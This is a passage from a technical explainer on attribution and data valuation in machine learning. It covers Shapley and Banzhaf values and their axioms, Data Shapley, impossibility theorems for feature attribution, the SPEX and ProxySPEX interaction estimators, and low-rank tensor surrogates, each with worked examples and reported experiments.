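| Banzhaf | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.5 |

The rules differ in how many other units they assume to be present. If each of the others is present with probability $p$, the new term adds $6p^2$ to a unit's average effect. Setting $p=1$ gives the leave-one-out share of 6, and $p=0.5$ gives the Banzhaf share of 1.5. Averaging over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley share of 2. Integrated gradients matched the Shapley values in the original example because it similarly averages slopes along a path.

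### The axioms behind the Shapley value

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, state as follows:

- Dummy player: a unit that adds the same amount to every subset gets that amount.
- Symmetry: two units that always have the same effect get the same score.
- Linearity: if the behaviour score is a weighted sum of two scores, each unit's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.
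- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)$, assuming that $v(\emptyset)=0$.

The multilinear expansion shows why only one rule is left. Linearity lets us treat each term separately. In the term $6abc$, the dummy axiom gives any fourth unit nothing, symmetry gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to 6, so each gets 2. Dropping efficiency leaves a family of rules called semivalues, which includes the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect.

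How convincing this is depends on the purpose. Efficiency makes sense for dividing a payment, but Wang and Jia note that many applications use only the ranking of the units, so the total doesn't matter. Symmetry is also open to question. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) lists several rules that relax it, including some that allow only certain orders. Suppose $a$ is in an earlier layer than $c$, and we average only over orders in which $a$ comes first. The shares change from 5, 3 and 2 to 4, 2 and 4, because $c$ now gets the whole joint effect. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects that equal splitting ignores the geometry of the change from one input to another.

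The axioms also take $v$ as given, but $v$ depends on how researchers define absence. SHAP, which computes Shapley values for input features, has two main versions. The interventional version replaces absent features with values drawn independently of the present ones. The conditional version averages over the values that are likely given the present features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. The interventional version gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the conditional version gives each feature half, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to predict the output. Both sets of scores satisfy the axioms for their own $v$.

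### Getting the values from regression

With uniformly random subsets, a unit's least-squares coefficient is the average score with the unit minus the average score without it. Each subset that contains the unit pairs with the same subset without it, so this difference is the average effect of adding the unit, with all subsets weighted equally, which is the unit's Banzhaf value.

Wang and Jia estimate this difference directly from random subsets. Every trial contributes to every unit's estimate, so the number of trials needed for a given maximum error grows only with $\log n$. Estimating each unit separately would take about $n$ times as many. They also prove that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that can be estimated as a difference of averages over subsets drawn from a single distribution.

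Shapley values need a weighted regression. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses one, gives a subset of size $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

and requires the fit to match $v$ exactly on the empty and full sets. Small and large subsets count for much more than medium-sized ones. With 100 units, the 100 subsets of size 1 together have about 25 times as much weight as all the subsets of size 50. Uniform sampling, by contrast, produces mostly medium-sized subsets.

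With three units, all six subsets between the empty and full sets have equal weight, which makes the result easy to check. The coefficients must add up to $v(N)$, so the predicted score for a pair is $v(N)$ minus the third unit's coefficient. The error for the pair is therefore the gap between the third unit's coefficient and its leave-one-out effect. The error for a single unit is the gap between its coefficient and its effect alone. The squared error would be smallest if each coefficient were halfway between its unit's two effects. With the $6abc$ term included, these midpoints are 8, 6 and 5, which add up to 19. The coefficients have to add up to 16, so the regression subtracts 1 from each, giving the Shapley values 7, 5 and 4.

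### An index for pairs

A list of Shapley values can't show how the units depend on one another. The additive function $5a+3b+2c$ has the same values as the original example, but removing $a$ and $b$ lowers it by 8 instead of 10. The Shapley interaction index separates the two functions by averaging the interaction of a pair over the possible sets of other units:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

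In the original example, the index is −6 for $a$ and $b$, +4 for $a$ and $c$, and 0 for $b$ and $c$. For the additive function, all three are 0. The signs show which pairs are redundant and which are complementary, but the index is an average. With the $6abc$ term, the interaction of $a$ and $b$ is −6 when $c$ is absent and 0 when it is present, so the index is −3.

### Valuing training data

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data. Their method, Data Shapley, puts the examples in a random order, adds them one at a time, retrains the model after each addition, and credits each example with the change in performance. It then averages each example's credit over many orders. For 1,000 examples, a single order could take 1,000 training runs. To reduce the number of runs, the method stops once performance is close to that of the full dataset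 and gives the remaining examples in that order no credit. Ghorbani and Zou require only the first three axioms and state that these determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. The Banzhaf value also satisfies them, so efficiency is needed to single out the Shapley value.

In tests on three datasets with some wrong labels, the mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest values. Inspecting examples in order of value, starting with the lowest, found the errors sooner than inspecting them in order of leave-one-out effect, which did no better than random order for two of the three models. Ghorbani and Zou also valued the records of 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large medical database, as training data for predicting breast and skin cancer. Removing the patients with the lowest values improved the predictions.

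They also valued whole slices, treating each of 22 health centres as a unit. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suggest that this is because age was the strongest predictor in the full population, but Nottingham patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age. A negative value may therefore mean that a slice's records differ from the test data, even if the records are accurate.

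*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. But neural networks pose a problem, because training twice on the same data gives different results. Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, but only 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, which means the latter two rankings were close to random.

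A rule's safety margin is the smallest total disturbance of the $2^n$ subset scores that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples. Two examples are clearly different if adding one instead of the other changes the score by at least $\tau$ on average at every subset size. The margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out effects and $2^{n/2-1}\tau$ for Banzhaf values, the largest of any semivalue. With 20 examples, the Banzhaf margin is $512\tau$, compared with about $13\tau$ for Shapley values. Rules that weight subsets unevenly are less robust because noise in the few subsets with high weights has a large effect.

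The exponential margin gives limited protection when every score is noisy, because the total disturbance also grows exponentially. If the noise in each score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the total disturbance for 20 examples is about $1{,}024\sigma$, so the Banzhaf ranking is safe only if $\sigma$ is below about $\tau/2$. The guarantees for the other rules are much weaker, but they assume the worst possible noise, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

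The practical results are also less one-sided than the theory. When Wang and Jia weighted training examples by their values, Banzhaf values gave the highest accuracy on 10 of 13 datasets and tied on one. The gains were often small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2 per cent with Banzhaf values and 63.5 per cent with Shapley values. In finding mislabelled examples, Banzhaf values came first on only six datasets. Shapley values had a slightly higher average F1 score (0.35 against 0.33), which combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of the examples it flags that are mislabelled.

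Neither method is practical for a large language model, because both need many retrained models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing up the progress made in each training step. For a batch of examples, they ask how much the loss on a validation text would have fallen if only a subset of the batch had contributed to the update. By linearity, an example's values for the separate steps add up to its value for the whole run. In the first-order version, the value for one step is

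$$\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the two gradients are those of the validation loss and the example's loss. The relative error of this approximation was generally below 10 per cent on GPT-2, and below 4 per cent for a second-order version. With enough GPU memory, the fastest implementation takes no longer than ordinary training.

About 16 per cent of the Pile, a large public text collection, received negative values. Removing that text sped up training and improved the model. General text contributed most early in training, while text related to the test task contributed more later. Training text also received substantial credit when the validation text was a complete rewrite of it on the same topic.

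In the first-order version, however, using the Shapley value makes no difference, because the approximation is additive within each step, and leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical for an additive function. The second-order version includes interactions, but only between examples in the same batch. Both versions start each step from the parameters that the full dataset produced. If two copies of a document appear in different batches, the method doesn't measure what the second copy would have contributed had the model never seen the first. The values therefore measure the data's contribution to this run, which can differ from the effect of removing the data and retraining. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds the practical objection that the validation data must be available before training starts.

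### Neurons and attention heads

When the units are internal parts of a model, one random order takes about one forward pass per unit. Averaging over 1,000 orders would take about 144,000 passes per prompt for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. For a dictionary of 2 million latents, even one order would take about 2 million passes.

COAR's regression on random ablations is more feasible. Because it keeps 90 or 95 per cent of the components in each trial, its coefficients lie roughly between Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects. Ablating half of the components in each trial would give Banzhaf values, but these would measure effects in a badly damaged network.

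### What happens when a unit is duplicated

Wang and Jia note that an example's value falls when similar examples are added to the training set. How far it falls depends on the rule. Suppose we add an exact copy of $a$ to the original three units, and either copy can do everything $a$ did.

| Unit | Leave-one-out, before and after | Shapley, before and after | Banzhaf, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
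| a | 4 → 0 | 5 → 2.67 | 5 → 2.5 |
| copy of a | none → 0 | none → 2.67 | none → 2.5 |
| b | 0 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 1.5 |
| c | 4 → 4 | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 3 |

The total is still 10, but the shares of all three original units have changed under both averaging rules. Unit $c$ gains because it is now more likely to have a partner, and $b$ loses because it has two substitutes. If the units were datasets and payments were proportional to Shapley values, the owner of $a$ would earn 5.33 instead of 5 by submitting the same data twice. Under the Banzhaf rule, the owner's combined value would stay at 5.

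Individual scores can become tiny when there are many copies. If any one of ten copies is enough to produce an effect of 6, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.6 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.012. The same applies to latents if a larger dictionary splits one feature into several near-copies. A low score may therefore reflect how the researcher divided the model into units, even if the feature as a whole has a large effect.

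### The impossibility theorem

A different objection is that scores with attractive axioms may not help people answer the questions they use them for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies complete and linear methods for scoring input features. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

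The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score slightly would make a loan more likely. Near the actual input, the output might rise or fall as a feature increases, or depend on it in some other way. The theorem shows that a test based only on complete and linear scores cannot distinguish any two of these possibilities more reliably than random guessing if it has to work for every model in a sufficiently rich class.

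A feature can have the same score in two models even if increasing it raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Suppose two models each take a single feature, and both output 0 at its baseline value of 0 and 1 at its actual value of 1. By completeness, the feature's score is 1 in both. The first model's output rises steadily, so increasing the feature beyond 1 raises it further. The second model's output climbs to 2 at a feature value of 0.5 and then falls, so increasing the feature beyond 1 lowers it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. For any local behaviour and any score, they construct a model that has both by adjusting its output where the change affects the baseline average but not the model's behaviour near the input.

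The theorem requires inputs that are continuous, or at least have more than a few possible values, and a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood. The class of models must also be flexible enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and the scores do give the right answer for linear models. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the theorem doesn't show that the two contradict each other.

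To check whether the worst-case result matters for models found in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They then tested how well attribution methods could show whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

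The theorem doesn't apply directly to units that are either present or absent, but Shapley values can mislead in a similar way for them. In $v = a - 2ab$, the Shapley value of $a$ is 0, even though adding $a$ raises the score by 1 when $b$ is absent and lowers it by 1 when $b$ is present. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against reading a Shapley value near zero as no effect. Some medical researchers read scores this way when choosing who could join a clinical trial.

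*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models can differ in which of two collinear features matters more, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair unordered) at once. Retraining may then reverse the ranking even if each set of scores is correct for its own model.

### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature, one can change the feature many times and check whether the output changes. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90 per cent of sensitive cases without false alarms. This works because the evaluations measure the behaviour itself, but the number required grows exponentially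 with the number of features that change together.

A second answer is to restrict the models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the original set. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow trees. Günther and colleagues conjecture more broadly that only simple models allow useful explanations of individual predictions at every input, which fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. That would help an auditor but offers little to someone studying a large network that nobody can show to be simple.

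The third reply is to train the scores for the task. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, a method that learns the order in which to keep a model's parts. Its scores aren't complete, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the order unchanged. They aren't linear either, because a unit scored on its own keeps its starting score of 0. Arora and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the user chooses the loss the scores should minimise, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

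The second point is stronger, because a method can fall outside the theorem and still be uninformative. For instance, Banzhaf values aren't complete, yet they are 5, 3 and 2 for both the original example and $5a+3b+2c$. If training on a task succeeds, it gives a positive reason to trust the scores for that task. An order learned by keeping some parts and replacing the rest is evidence about which parts to keep under that kind of replacement, but it doesn't predict how the behaviour would respond to a small change in one part.

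## Estimating the interactions themselves

A thousand units form 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 8 trillion sets of five. A regression could still give every pair its own coefficient, but not every set of five. To estimate interactions among so many units, a researcher has to assume that the subset function has some structure. One possible assumption is that only a few interactions matter (sparsity). Another is that interactions are nested, so that a large set of units interacts only if smaller sets within it do too. A researcher could also assume that similar subsets have similar scores (smoothness), or that a short sum of simple products reproduces the whole function (low rank). Second-order influence functions require no retraining, but they cover only pairs and small changes to a trained model.

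### The Fourier form

The methods based on sparsity and nesting use the expansion that Saunshi and colleagues used to explain datamodels, also called the Fourier form. With $\phi_i$ equal to 1 when unit $i$ is present and −1 when it is absent, it is

$$v = \sum_{T} F(T)\prod_{i\in T}\phi_i, \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} v(S)\prod_{i\in T}\phi_i(S).$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ is the average score over all subsets, after flipping the sign of each score for which an odd number of the units in $T$ are absent. The three-unit example has a constant of 5.5 and coefficients of 2.5 for $a$, 1.5 for $b$, 1 for $c$, −1.5 for the pair $ab$ and +1 for the pair $ac$. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its average interaction, which is −6 for $ab$ and +4 for $ac$.

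The multilinear expansion contains the same information, but noise affects it more. Its coefficient for a set of five units is a signed sum of 32 scores, so independent errors in the scores combine to about 5.7 times the error in one score. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so errors tend to cancel. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier algorithm based on the multilinear expansion failed in practice for this reason.

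The Fourier form also has a drawback, because a rule that is simple to state can be far from sparse in it. If a score is 1 only when both $a$ and $b$ are present, and 0 otherwise, it equals $(1+\phi_a+\phi_b+\phi_a\phi_b)/4$, which has four terms. A score that is 1 only when ten units are all present has 1,024 terms, each with a coefficient of 1/1,024.

### SPEX: chosen subsets and decoding

Kang and colleagues built SPEX to find interactions between words in a prompt, such as "never" and "fails" in a film review. SPEX needs only subsets of units and the model's score for each subset, so the units can be anything a researcher can switch on and off.

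SPEX draws its subsets in batches of 256 rather than independently. Eight switches each control a random selection of the units, and each combination of switch settings produces one subset. Within a batch, some interactions have the same value as each other in every subset, so only the sum of their coefficients can be measured. In the three-unit example, a batch could consist of {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, b, c}. In all four subsets, $\phi_c$ equals $\phi_a\phi_b$, so the batch cannot separate the coefficient of $c$ from that of the pair $ab$.

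To pull the sums apart, SPEX repeats the batch with some units reversed, so that they are absent where they were present and the other way round. Reversing $c$ changes the sign of every coefficient whose set includes $c$:

| Coefficients in the sum | Their values | First batch | Batch with $c$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $bc$ | 2.5 and 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $b$ and $ac$ | 1.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
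| $ab$ and $c$ | −1.5 and 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The two batches together cover all eight subsets, so this saves nothing with three units. With hundreds of units, one batch covers only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. The method then relies on sparsity, which means that most of the 256 sums will contain at most one large coefficient.

The next step is to find out which set that coefficient belongs to. Its sign changes in a repeat only if its set contains an odd number of the reversed units, so each repeat shows whether that number is odd or even. Suppose there are eight units, numbered 0 to 7 in binary, and three repeats reverse the units with a 1 in the first, second and third digit respectively. If the coefficient belongs to unit 5 (101), its sign changes in the first and third repeats. If it belongs to the pair of units 3 (011) and 5 (101), its sign changes in the first and second.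 The same happens for unit 6 (110), so these three repeats can't distinguish the pair from unit 6.

More repeats can distinguish such sets if the reversed units are well chosen. SPEX chooses them with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications that locates several errors in a message from a few check digits. About $t\log_2 n$ repeats are enough to identify any set of up to $t$ units. Kang and colleagues use $t=5$, which takes about 50 repeats for 1,000 units. SPEX can identify smaller sets despite some noise, such as a set of three when noise has reversed two of the signs. When decoding fails, SPEX changes the least certain signs and tries again.

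Some sums still contain two or more large coefficients. To separate them, SPEX uses three batches with different random switches, because coefficients that share a sum in one batch will probably be in different sums in another. After decoding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the sums that contain it in all three batches. If SPEX had decoded a coefficient of 1.5 for $b$ from another batch, subtracting it from the sum of 2.5 in the table would leave 1 for the pair $ac$. SPEX repeats this until it can decode no more coefficients.

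The total is about $3\times256\times5\log_2 n$ trials, or 38,000 for 1,000 units and only about twice that for a million. But the three batches have just 768 sums in total, so if a function had thousands of large coefficients, nearly every sum would contain several and the decoding would fail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. They also point out that SPEX is unnecessary when there are few units, because one can list all the small interactions and fit them with the lasso.

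### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of trials by adding the nesting assumption. To check it, they ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images to find the strongest interactions in each. When they removed one unit from an interaction, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the assumption holds for words and image patches, but it might not hold for training data or internal parts.

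ProxySPEX draws subsets at random, with each unit present half the time, and measures their scores. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to those scores. A decision tree predicts a score by checking, one after another, whether particular units are present. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees are the "proxy" in the method's name because they stand in for the model.

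One tree is enough for the three-unit example. It asks whether $a$ is present. If not, it asks about $b$ and predicts 0 or 6. If so, it asks about $c$ and predicts 6 or 10. In Fourier form, the two branches are

$$a \text{ absent: } 3 + 3\phi_b, \qquad a \text{ present: } 8 + 2\phi_c .$$

Their average, $5.5 + 1.5\phi_b + \phi_c$, gives the terms without $a$. Half the difference between them, multiplied by $\phi_a$, gives the terms with $a$: $2.5\phi_a - 1.5\phi_a\phi_b + \phi_a\phi_c$. Adding the two gives the full Fourier form. ProxySPEX applies this rule at every question in every tree, adds up the results and keeps the largest coefficients. In the tests on reviews and images, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set's accuracy. ProxySPEX may then re-estimate the coefficients it kept by regression, if this predicts better in cross-validation.

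Trees suit nested interactions because they grow one split at a time, and each split must reduce the error by itself. But suppose the score is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is present, and 0 otherwise. The Fourier form is $0.5 - 0.5\phi_a\phi_b$, with no term for either unit alone. Splitting on $a$ or $b$ first would not reduce the error, so nothing favours starting with either. In a simulation with ten interactions of five units each and no smaller ones, the trees did poorly. Ordinary redundancy and complementarity are less prone to this problem, because units that can replace each other, or that work only together, also have separate effects when averaged over random subsets.

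On reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX was as accurate as SPEX with about a tenth of the trials. The total time fell less, to between a third and a fifth of SPEX's, because fitting ProxySPEX's trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding.

### Training images and attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the 50,000 training images. Those images form about 1.25 billion possible pairs. For each of 60 test images, six from each class, they extracted the strongest redundant and complementary interactions.

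The redundant groups consisted of training images that looked very similar to one another and to the test image. The complementary groups often combined images with different features, sometimes from different classes, like the vehicle images in the first section.

The evidence here is a collection of pictures. Butler and colleagues did not retrain networks without the groups to check whether the joint effects were real. They also ran far fewer trials relative to the number of units than in their tests on text. Their rule of thumb for those tests was between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ trials, but for 50,000 images, 300,000 trials is only 0.38 times $n\log_2 n$.

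To sort the interactions, Butler and colleagues converted the Fourier coefficients to the multilinear form. This adds another difficulty, because a pair's multilinear coefficient describes what happens when every other unit is absent. For training data, this means comparing networks trained on two images, one image and none, when all the actual networks were trained on 25,000. Butler and colleagues call their sorting rule a heuristic and report that, for one picture of a frog, it mislabelled two redundant images of birds as complementary because of larger interactions involving the same birds.

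The attention-head experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and measured its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Butler and colleagues studied three groups of 96 heads, one from the first three layers, one from three middle layers and one from the last three. For each group they ran 5,000 random ablations, setting the removed heads to zero and scaling up the rest of the layer to compensate. Each ablation took about 1.7 seconds on a single GPU, so each group took roughly two and a half hours.

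They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep when only a given number could stay. The ProxySPEX function has few enough terms that an integer program, a standard tool for yes-or-no choices, can find the set with the highest predicted score. On 111 other questions, models pruned this way were more accurate than models pruned with an additive lasso or with the best of 5,000 random sets, at every pruning level they tried and in all three groups of layers. As the first section mentioned, interactions play a greater role in later layers, and this was especially clear for heads within the same layer.

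These results show that interactions are useful for choosing heads, but they don't show that trees are needed to find them. The 96 heads in a group form only 4,560 pairs, so a lasso could have included every pair, but the comparison doesn't test this. The test set is also so small that each question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so minor differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

### Interaction degree and tensor rank

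Heidari and colleagues, in their October 2026 work on tensor network datamodels, replace sparsity with low rank. They distinguish two ways in which a subset function can be complicated. Its interaction degree is the number of units in the largest term of its multilinear expansion. Its rank is the smallest number $R$ of products needed to write it as

$$v(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{n}(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj}z_j).$$

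Each product contains one factor per unit, and each factor takes one value if the unit is present and another if it is absent.

Suppose a model can answer a question only if its training data contained $k$ facts, each in a different slice. The subset function is $z_1z_2\cdots z_k$. It has degree $k$ because its largest term contains all $k$ slices, but it has rank one because it is a single product. When $k$ is 10, a surrogate limited to pairs or triples cannot represent this function, whose Fourier form has 1,024 terms. The average accuracy over $m$ such questions has rank at most $m$, however many facts each question needs.

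The three-unit example has a rank of two:

$$v = 6(1-a)\,b + a\,(6+4c).$$

These two products are the two branches of the tree in the previous example.

A sum of $R$ products has $2nR$ adjustable numbers. With 24 units and a rank of four, that is 192, compared with 2,325 coefficients for all terms up to triples. To fit the surrogate, Heidari and colleagues start from random values and adjust them by gradient descent until the predictions match the measured scores. They choose the rank using subsets set aside for validation.

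Redundancy raises the rank of the sum-of-products form. If a question needs $k$ facts and each appears in two interchangeable slices, the form needs $2^k$ products, or 1,024 for ten facts. A tensor train avoids this by arranging the units in a line and passing a short list of numbers along it. Each unit multiplies the list by one of two small matrices, depending on whether the unit is present. For the ten-fact question, two numbers are enough, one to record whether all earlier facts have been covered and one to record whether the current fact is still missing. This works only if slices that teach the same fact are next to each other. With a poor order, the list may have to track many half-covered facts, which requires much larger matrices.

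Low rank is the wrong assumption when there are many unrelated interactions. If 24 units form 12 separate pairs that each add something to the score, the function has degree two, but Heidari and colleagues' theorem gives it a rank of 12. A regression on pairs would represent this function more compactly.

### Kernel surrogates

A kernel surrogate instead relies on smoothness, the assumption that similar subsets produce similar outputs. Its prediction for a new subset is a weighted sum of that subset's similarities to all the subsets already tried. With one common kernel, the similarity of two subsets is $e^{-\gamma D}$, where $D$ is the number of units in exactly one of them. At $\gamma = 0.5$, subsets that differ in one unit have a similarity of 0.61, and subsets that differ in ten have a similarity of 0.007.

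This approach can represent interactions of any size without listing them, but it favours small ones. At $\gamma=0.5$, the kernel's Fourier weight on an interaction falls by a factor of about four for each additional unit. The approach also has trouble with sudden changes. For example, removing the last document that teaches a fact may destroy the behaviour, even though the subsets before and after differ in only one unit.

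Zhenshuo Zhang, Minxuan Duan and Hongyang Zhang proposed kernel surrogates for this purpose in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026). Heidari and colleagues argue that standard kernels do not use low-rank structure. They fitted an ordinary kernel of the type described here in their experiments, so the comparisons below test the general approach and not Zhang, Duan and Zhang's specific method.

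### The 24-group task

Heidari and colleagues' main experiment uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 31. Each question gives a starting number and three symbols that each add a fixed amount. Starting from 2, for example, symbols that add 4, 7 and 3 lead to 6, 13 and 16. The model must learn these amounts from its training data. For each of ten symbol sequences, the chosen training groups determine whether the model learns two of the three symbols. Three interchangeable groups teach each of these two. The ideal subset function therefore has a degree of six but a rank of only four, or two for a well-ordered tensor train.

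For every subset, they trained a small transformer from scratch for 1,000 steps and used the log-probability of the correct final number as the behaviour score. The table compares the surrogates on two tests. The first is to predict the scores of 256 new random subsets, where an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The second is to predict how much the score falls when all three groups that teach one symbol are removed from the full set. All the surrogates start with a curve that depends only on how many groups are present, and the first row shows that curve alone.

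| Surrogate | Random subsets, 512 trials | Random subsets, 1,024 trials | Joint removal, 1,024 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.698 |
| Additive | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| All pairs (degree-2 ridge) | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| All pairs and triples (degree-3 ridge) | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Selected terms up to triples (degree-3 OMP) | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.292 |
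| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

With 512 trials, both low-rank surrogates predicted random subsets better than any of the others did with 1,024. The tensor train's lead on joint removal is less secure, because it appeared only with 1,024 trials. The kernel did best with 256 trials, and the sum of products did best with 512.

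Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds a sparse formula by repeatedly adding the term that best explains the remaining error. With 1,024 trials, it had a lower error than degree-2 ridge on random subsets (0.271 against 0.348). On joint removal, however, its error was about three times as large as ridge's (6.292 against 2.125) and much larger than that of the curve that ignores which groups are present. This is probably because the two tests cover different parts of the subset function. A random subset contains about 12 of the 24 groups, whereas joint removal compares the full set with a set of 21. Among 1,024 random subsets, only about 0.14 are expected to contain 21 or more groups. A given triple is complete in one random subset out of eight, but every triple is complete in the full set, so errors in all the triple coefficients can add up.

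The task also favours low rank by design. One of the candidate orders that Heidari and colleagues gave the tensor train was based on which groups teach which symbol, and a researcher with real data might not know this. A third low-rank version, which arranges the units in a branching hierarchy, did worse than the additive surrogate. Its error was 0.766 with 1,024 trials.

Heidari and colleagues tested how well the surrogates identify interactions on a smaller version of the task, with 12 groups. Each question needs three symbols, and two groups teach each symbol, so 8 of the 220 possible triples cover all three symbols. They ranked all the triples by predicted interaction and measured average precision, which is 1 if the 8 correct triples come first. With 160 new trials, the tensor train scored 0.762 and degree-3 ridge scored 0.318, but ridge scored higher with 48 or 64 trials.

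Finding the right interactions did not always lead to better data selection. In the 24-group task, each surrogate fitted to 1,024 trials was used to select the best three groups for each of the ten sequences. The tensor train selected a complete set for eight sequences, while degree-3 ridge, the kernel and even OMP did so for all ten.

### Results from fine-tuning

With more ordinary training, some ways of modelling interactions improved predictions and others did not. The units in the Sport–Music experiment were ten groups of documents, arranged in five pairs, each with one group about a sport and one about an associated type of music. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 96 times on 88 different subsets. On new subsets, a single sum-of-products surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.668, compared with 0.579 for the additive surrogate. Adding pairwise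 terms to the additive surrogate did not improve its predictions. Its $R^2$ was 0.565 with terms for all pairs and 0.556 with terms for only the five matching sport–music pairs.

The gain of 0.089 is about as large as the standard deviation across different splits of the same 88 subsets, which was 0.084 for the low-rank surrogate. The result also depends on how the surrogate is fitted. Choosing the best of eight fits gave 0.616, lower than the single fit, while averaging over several ranks gave 0.734. Low rank had no advantage in identifying the interactions. The sum of products and a version of the pair regression each found four of the five expected pairs.

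The AG News experiment, on classifying news articles by topic, used eight groups of training text that differed in length, duplication, wrong labels and topic. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa, on each of the 256 subsets of these groups to calculate the exact Banzhaf and Shapley values. The table shows each surrogate's median relative error when estimating these values from 128 subsets.

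| Method | Banzhaf values | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.170 | 0.356 |
| All pairs | 0.201 | 0.372 |
| Kernel | 0.172 | 0.337 |
| Sum of products | 0.174 | 0.336 |
| Tensor train | 0.163 | 0.329 |
| KernelSHAP | not applicable | 0.123 |

The tensor train's lead over the other surrogates is small, and KernelSHAP was far more accurate for Shapley values. Kernels and surrogates with a limited degree did better than the low-rank ones when Heidari and colleagues combined the results for different numbers of trials.

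Kernels were also the most accurate in some of the other comparisons. One used a simple classifier that took the internal activations of a Qwen model as input. The units were ten groups of the classifier's training examples, and three of the groups had wrong labels. The kernel's error in predicting leave-one-out effects was 0.009, against 0.077 for the tensor train. In another comparison, the units were 500 worked examples that could appear in a model's prompt, four at a time. For school mathematics problems, the kernel predicted slightly better than either low-rank form after 800 trials. No surrogate was best in every comparison, as one would expect if different behaviours have different structure.

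Interactions can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues trained models on arithmetic expressions with two to five operators. They split the examples of each length into two halves, giving eight units. For questions with five operators, the two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time the model learned the skill. By the end of training they were redundant, with an average interaction of about −0.20 in accuracy. Over the same period, the share of the variation an additive model could not explain fell from a peak of about 66 per cent to 22 per cent. An interaction measured in a finished model may therefore have the opposite sign from the one it had while the model was learning.

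### What the trials take

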